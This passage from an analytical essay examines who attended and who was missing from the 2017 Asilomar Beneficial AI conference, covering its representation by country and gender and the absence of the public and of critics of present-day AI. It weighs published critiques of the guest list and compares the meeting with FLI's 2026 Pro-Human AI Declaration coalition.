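There is also some evidence that the conference helped form new connections, but it is weaker. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy hoped to "improve connections" between OpenAI and groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests that those connections were still weak. Seven people from OpenAI and nine from the institute had just spent several days at Asilomar. Leike, one of the nine, later worked at OpenAI. Tallinn became an OpenAI donor about a year after the conference. Four participants, Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Martina Kunz and Rossi, were on the organising committee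 of the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, a similar meeting. But Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kunz all worked in Cambridge, so only Rossi's involvement needs much explaining.

McCauley joined OpenAI's board within two years of the conference. Nobody has documented an earlier connection, though she could easily have had one.

Hindsight also makes the meeting look more important than it may have been. The tables above include people because they became prominent, and most of the other participants never led an AI company or joined OpenAI's board. On current evidence, selection explains most of the pattern, and the conference probably strengthened existing ties more often than it created new ones.

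FLI's full invitation list, especially the names of people who declined, would be the best test of the meeting's effect. If those who declined did as well as similar people who came, and worked with the other guests just as often, the meeting itself probably made little difference. Dated emails could show which pairs of later colleagues first made contact at Asilomar. The seating plans for the lunch discussions might also help. If FLI assigned tables more or less at random, and people who shared a table later worked together unusually often, that would be good evidence that the meeting formed new ties.

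## Who was absent, and does the criticism of the guest list hold up?

A name missing from the photo list doesn't show that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) didn't invite that person. Eric Horvitz is missing, though he helped organise the conference. Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known AI researchers, are missing too. Hinton had a bad back that made sitting painful and travel hard, and Li was moving from Stanford to Google. FLI may well have invited both.

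The evidence is better for three other people. Bill Hibbard indicates in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that FLI did not invite him, Ben Goertzel or David Hanson. Hibbard, who wrote about AI safety and ethics, had been a guest at FLI's Puerto Rico meeting in 2015. Goertzel chaired a conference series on artificial general intelligence, and Hanson ran a robotics company. In 2016, the three had argued that the public should know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. Two of the Asilomar principles call for transparency, but only about the causes of harm and decisions in court. Hibbard thought this much too narrow and refused to sign the principles.

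Hibbard's transparency proposal would probably have failed even if all three men had come. They could have proposed a stronger principle in the small groups, but it would then have needed the support of 90% of participants. If all 156 people on the photo list answered the final survey, 16 objections were enough to block a principle, and Alphabet alone had at least 15 people there. Hibbard himself expected many people to object that transparency would take away their competitive advantage.

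### Countries

Scott Siskind wrote on Slate Star Codex that the participants were mostly Americans and Europeans. Some had good connections in their own governments, but they realised they lacked similar contacts in the Chinese and Russian AI communities. He thought such contacts might help defuse an AI arms race, and he asked any Chinese or Russian AI scientists among his readers to get in touch.

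The programme supports his description. Of the 51 speakers at the main conference, only Yoshua Bengio, in Canada, and Andrew Ng, at Baidu, worked for organisations outside the United States and Europe. The workshop also had Toby Walsh and Ramana Kumar from Australia. Baidu was the only Asian organisation on either schedule, and neither schedule listed any from Russia, Africa or Latin America.

Ng's connection to China was weak, since he ran Baidu's AI research largely from California and announced two months after the conference that he was leaving the company. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo is on the photo list but did not speak. A few participants, such as Ilya Sutskever and Vitalik Buterin, were born in Russia but had made their careers in North America.

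The Future of Life Institute's description of its meetings as bringing together experts "from across the globe" overstates how international this one was. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that he looked forward to "more partners from around the world". The Institute later posted the principles in Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Korean and German. The translations made the principles easier to sign, but the participants had already settled the wording.

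Some of the participants tried to make the field more international that autumn. On 12 October 2017 the University of Tokyo held Beneficial AI Tokyo with a Japanese company, Araya, and two Cambridge research centres. The organisers observed that most groups working on beneficial AI were Western, and mainly from English-speaking countries. They wanted a "genuinely global community", with a particular focus on Japan. The breakout topics included how to avoid an arms race, who gets a voice in AI ethics, and what AI could do for the world's poorest billion people.

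Six of the 21 people on the Tokyo programme had been at Asilomar: Matsuo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huw Price, Viktoriya Krakovna, Francesca Rossi and Jaan Tallinn. Ten of the 21, including Matsuo, worked in Japan. Danit Gal came from Peking University and Bing Song from the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, whose chairman and president had both been at Asilomar. But neither Gal nor Song worked for a Chinese AI company, and the programme listed no Russian organisation. The Tokyo meeting did much more to fill the gap in Japanese representation than the gaps that had worried Siskind.

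### Gender

Judging by first names, 29 of the 156 people on Conn's photo list, or about 19%, were women. Names don't always indicate gender, but two or three mistakes would change the figure by less than two percentage points.

Scherer (2016), in *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World*, cites a Bloomberg report that 86.3% of those at the previous year's NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, were men, so at most 13.7% were women. The same share at Asilomar would have been about 21 women, so Asilomar did slightly better. But FLI had an easier task, because it chose its guests individually and could also draw on law, philosophy and the social sciences, whereas attendance at NIPS largely reflected who worked in machine learning.

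Women were less common on stage. Eight of the 51 main speakers (16%) and six of the 35 workshop speakers were women. The first four sessions of the main conference each had one female speaker, and in two of them it was Krakovna. The last session, on law, policy and ethics, had five women among its 17 speakers. Rossi was the only woman on the seven-member scientific organising committee.

FLI had good reason to know about the problem, because it had published Matt Scherer's article on its website six months before the conference. Scherer recalled an earlier AI conference where all 15 or so speakers on the first day were men. He suspected that more women, and more people of African, Hispanic or Middle Eastern descent, would bring different ideas of what intelligence is and where research should go. He also cited a newspaper column by Kate Crawford, who argued that developers were building sexism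 and racism into their algorithms, and FLI invited both Scherer and Crawford to speak.

Scherer described AI conferences in general as predominantly white. Asilomar probably was too, but FLI published no figures, and names and photographs are an unreliable guide to ethnicity.

### The public, the press and workers

Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, writing in the *Guardian* in February 2017, criticised the absence of the public, journalists and experts in responsible innovation, a field that studies how to bring society's concerns into the early development of a technology. But they found the group more intellectually diverse than the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

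Maynard is in the seated row of the group photo. He worked on responsible innovation himself, so the field had at least one expert there. His attendance makes the article more credible, since he saw who was there.

The comparison with 1975 is fair. According to Blue and Hogan, most of the scientists at that meeting were molecular biologists, whereas the 2017 meeting had economists, philosophers, lawyers and arms-control specialists as well as computer scientists.

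However, the 2017 meeting seems to have had fewer journalists than the 1975 one, which included a few. The photo list has Siskind, a blogger, and Amara Angelica, who edited a technology news site for Ray Kurzweil, but no obvious reporter from a newspaper or magazine. Cade Metz wrote about the conference for *Wired* soon afterwards and quoted people who were there, but he probably did not attend. He is on neither the photo list nor the programme, FLI had kept the press out of its previous conference, and he could have done the interviews later.

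No trade union appears on the programme or the photo list either, though the main conference spent a whole afternoon on automation and jobs. Siskind reported on Slate Star Codex that many participants were very optimistic about teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to code. He wanted to ask how this would work when, by his figures, 30% to 50% of pupils fail high-school algebra, but the panel moved on before he found the statistic. A union official might have raised the question in time, or asked whether the drivers wanted to become programmers.

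The list includes no elected politicians. Martin Rees sat in the British House of Lords, whose members are not elected. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch came closest to representing the public, since they spoke for large membership or campaigning organisations, but they were not accountable to voters.

FLI promoted the principles as a guide for the whole field, and California's legislature expressed its support for them in 2018. This gave people who had no part in writing the principles more reason to care who did. If the principles had remained a statement of the participants' own views, FLI would have had a good answer in saying that a private conference doesn't need to represent the public, especially when its principles aren't binding.

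### Critics of present-day AI

Blue and Hogan make a broader case against the conference, arguing that it shut out the public, strengthened industry's control over AI, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In their account, speculation about future catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions. They write that views informed by those harms "were not represented" at the conference, and name six scholars and one organisation as conspicuously absent.

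| Example of an absence | On the photo list? | Position or best-known work |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Yes | Worked at Google; co-founded the AI Now Institute later in 2017 |
| Emily Bender | No | Co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models (2021) |
| Meredith Broussard | No | *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) |
| Joy Buolamwini | No | Co-wrote a study of bias in face-analysis software (2018) |
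| Timnit Gebru | No | Co-wrote the face-analysis study and the paper on language models |
| Safiya Noble | No | *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Did not exist | Gebru founded it in December 2021 |

Whittaker attended the conference and sat next to Max Tegmark in the group photo, though her attendance doesn't mean that she endorsed the principles. FLI could not have invited Gebru's organisation, because she founded it almost five years later.

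The absence of the other five is weaker evidence than it seems, because although all five are now leading critics of AI, their best-known work appeared after the conference. Gebru and Buolamwini were still graduate students at the time. But FLI invited at least one graduate student, Chelsea Finn, so it could have looked for promising critics as well as promising engineers.

Blue and Hogan could have chosen better examples. Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a bestseller about harmful algorithms, in September 2016. In May 2016, Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Both women were already prominent. Neither is on the photo list, though FLI may have invited them.

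The claim that nobody at the conference represented these concerns is also wrong. Crawford was on the law panel, and Romero led an organisation with a long record of fighting racial discrimination. Siskind wrote that participants kept returning to the difficulty of explaining an algorithm's decisions. He gave the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody knows.

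A more modest version of the argument holds up. Crawford and Romero spoke only on the last morning. The Future of Life Institute's 23 principles mention human rights, dignity, privacy and "cultural diversity", but not bias or discrimination. The closest is the principle on courts, under which an AI system's part in a decision should be satisfactorily explained. An explanation can help expose discrimination, but the principle doesn't require anyone to prevent it.

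### Longtermism and industry

Blue and Hogan name Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and Elon Musk as examples of longtermists among the speakers. Bostrom is a good example, but Kurzweil is better described as a technological optimist. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who are in the back row of the photo, were clearer examples, but neither gave a talk. Blue and Hogan credit MacAskill with coining the word "longtermism", and Ord, another Oxford philosopher, helped to develop the idea.

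The programme doesn't fit their description very well. They write that much of it centred on whether to permit innovation, ways around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligent AI. But the session on human-level AI covered whether it would happen at all, and the next was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The session on law was about updating legal systems and treaties, not avoiding regulation. Only five of the 23 principles come under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

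Counting sessions and principles may understate the longtermists' influence, though. FLI chose the guests, wrote the first draft of the principles and had given research grants to many of the participants, so it could influence the conference without filling the programme with its own speakers.

The argument about industry is stronger. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. By 2017 companies employed many of the leading AI researchers, and up to 19 of the 51 main speakers worked for companies or AI labs. Two of the sponsors, Musk and Tallinn, had invested in AI.

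Others had drawn a similar lesson before FLI adopted the Asilomar name. In 2000 Alexander Capron, a lawyer and medical ethicist, organised a meeting to reconsider the 1975 conference. Scientists, philosophers, historians, legal scholars and officials attended. According to Blue and Hogan, the attendees agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. FLI followed part of the attendees' advice by inviting people from more disciplines, but did little about the conflict of interest.

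Blue and Hogan go too far when they write that the people and institutions behind the conference all had a financial interest in AI development. Several of the organisers were academics, and one of the sponsors, MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, was a research centre. A critic can fairly argue that companies had a lot of influence over principles meant to guide them, while the people most exposed to their products had very little.

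### FLI's broader coalition in 2026

Nine years later FLI brought together a very different group. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced a declaration of 33 principles on 4 March 2026. Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions. Individual supporters included the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three people from Asilomar: Bengio, Stuart Russell and Whittaker. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now has 908 individual signatories, including Mustafa Suleyman, and 313 organisations.

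Most of these endorsers did not take part in the meeting that produced the text. It was held in New Orleans, and FLI gives the dates as 26 to 28 January 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) puts attendance at about 90 and describes church leaders sitting next to union representatives.

The Future of Life Institute's draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes with biographies of 100 people, including FLI staff and the event team. They stop at the surname Tan, so the list is probably incomplete, and a biography is weaker evidence of attendance than a photograph. The list still gives a good idea of whom FLI expected. The biographies include a manager from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, but nobody from the teachers' or actors' unions. They also include a rabbi, a pastor and an official of the Church of Jesus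 Christ of Latter-day Saints. Joann Bogard, whose son died at 15 after trying a social media "challenge", came from a parents' group. Bannon, Nader, Bengio and Russell have no biographies. Of the 100 people listed, only Anthony Aguirre, Katja Grace and Nate Soares had also been at Asilomar.

Judging by names and pronouns, more than 40 of the 100 were women, about double the proportion at Asilomar. The biographies include nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. So FLI could assemble a group with many more women, and with unions and churches, when it wanted a political coalition more than an agreement among AI researchers. But the guests were still mostly American, and the process was no more open to the public than Asilomar's. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

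Comparing the two sets of principles also gives a rough test of how much a guest list matters. Some of the 2017 wording survives almost unchanged in the 2026 text, such as the principle that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The 2026 text adds protections for children, families and faith communities, opposes monopolies, and calls for criminal penalties for some executives. These additions are consistent with the change in guests, but chatbots had also become part of everyday life by then, and FLI might have made some of the additions regardless of who attended.

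The AFL-CIO Tech Institute issued a separate statement with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, supporting the declaration's "spirit" but also asking for stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The declaration's 33 principles include neither. The institute also warned of "discriminatory" outcomes. The declaration, like the Asilomar principles, does not mention discrimination.
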